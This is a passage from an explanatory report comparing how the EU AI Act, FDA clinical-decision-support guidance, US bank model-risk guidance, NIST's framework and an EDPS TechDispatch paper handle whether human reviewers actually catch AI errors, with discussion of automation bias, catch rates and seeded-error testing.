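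TechDispatch suggests that operators might have to explain their decision when they reject an output. Requiring an explanation only for rejections could discourage operators from rejecting outputs, as having to type in corrections seemed to in the emissions experiment. Asking for reasons in a random sample of both acceptances and rejections would avoid this.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The supplier software probably isn't high-risk, because it rates companies rather than people.

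Most of these rules have yet to take effect. According to the National Law Review, they were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

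In the act, the provider is the company that develops a system and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The table summarises the most relevant duties. It is based on *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the act with the latest changes marked.

| Article | Main duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically |
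| 13 | Providers must explain the system's accuracy, limits and oversight measures |
| 14 | Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers must assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

Article 12 states the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but for most systems it does not list the fields they must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, where logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Even this list omits what each person thought before seeing the match and what evidence they examined.

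The minimum storage period may also be too short to measure reliance. If a bank deletes its logs after six months and most borrowers who default do so later, it cannot calculate its loan officers' catch rate. The act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator could argue for longer storage, but data-protection law may limit it.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on output automatically. Awareness is a low standard because a provider could meet it with an on-screen warning, even if the warning changed no one's decisions.

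For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. If two reviewers each catch 27% of wrong matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.73², or 47%. If the second reviewer merely endorses the first's conclusion, together they still catch only 27%. Auditors can't tell from a log of the reviewers' names whether the second reviewer checked the match independently.

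According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must have overseers with competence, training, authority and support. Authority and support would have helped the Polish advisers whose managers stopped them from intervening. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace. The article does not require organisations to measure how many errors their overseers catch.

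### What American guidance asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which software to regulate partly by whether users can independently review its recommendations. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria set by law. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decisions about care. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

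According to the CITI Program, the FDA recommends meeting the last criterion by explaining the software's intended use, the inputs it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and its known limitations. The FDA also recommends warnings about missing or unusual inputs in a particular case.

Software for urgent decisions generally fails the criterion because clinicians have no time for a review. This is a sensible use of the research on automation bias, which the FDA cites as a concern. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

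The criterion concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, so a developer can meet it without showing that doctors actually review the basis for a recommendation or that their review catches errors. In the dermatology experiment, doctors could review the AI's sources and still sometimes abandoned correct answers.

US bank regulators came closer to asking for results in their 2011 guidance on model risk. They told banks to record why staff overrode a model's output and to track how those overrides performed. If overrides consistently improved results, the bank was to consider revising the model. This tracking provides evidence about the outputs staff rejected, but not about the wrong ones they accepted.

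The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. It calls for organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. The assessment could include measuring catch rates, but the framework specifies no measure or minimum result.

### Requiring oversight or requiring it to work

TechDispatch, a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, sets the most demanding standard, under which oversight is effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes. It recommends standard metrics to test this, regular external audits of how far operators depend on the system, and planted test cases like those used in airport security. The paper does not interpret the law or represent the supervisor's official policy.

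| Source | Status | Must someone show that reviewers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties postponed | Not explicitly |
| FDA's 2026 guidance | Non-binding | No, for software that meets the four criteria |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | Supervisory guidance | Partly, through the results of overrides |
| NIST's framework | Voluntary | It asks for an assessment but sets no measure |
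| TechDispatch | Discussion paper | Yes, as a recommendation |

The AI Act may require proof that human oversight works, depending on whether regulators read "effectively" in Article 14 as a demand for results. But the article's detailed list covers what overseers must be able to do, and a provider could document most of that with instructions, training material and a stop button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists understanding the system and interpreting its output correctly among the key requirements. A test with known errors shows whether someone can use these skills, which a certificate for attending a training course does not.

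The act requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy but does not require anyone to declare the accuracy of the final decisions. Suppose a credit-scoring tool had the same results as the supplier software. The provider could truthfully declare 85% accuracy, and the bank could assign trained staff with full authority to override the tool, but their review would lower the accuracy of the final decisions to 83%.

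Discrimination can get past reviewers in the same way. TechDispatch describes a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from a biased AI and others from one designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, so their review did not filter out the bias.

There are reasonable objections to requiring proof. When errors are rare, measuring a catch rate takes thousands of cases or many seeded errors, which a small organisation may not have the resources to do. Companies could also manipulate a single required figure by planting obvious mistakes and reporting that their staff caught nearly all of them. Decisions without a clear right answer may have no catch rate to measure.

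These objections are a better argument for flexible tests than for no tests. Providers could run seeded-error tests with typical users before selling a system, which would spread the cost across all their customers. Deployers could then recheck a small random sample of accepted and rejected suggestions. If both had to publish the types of error they tested and the false rejection rate, regulators could at least tell when a test was easy.
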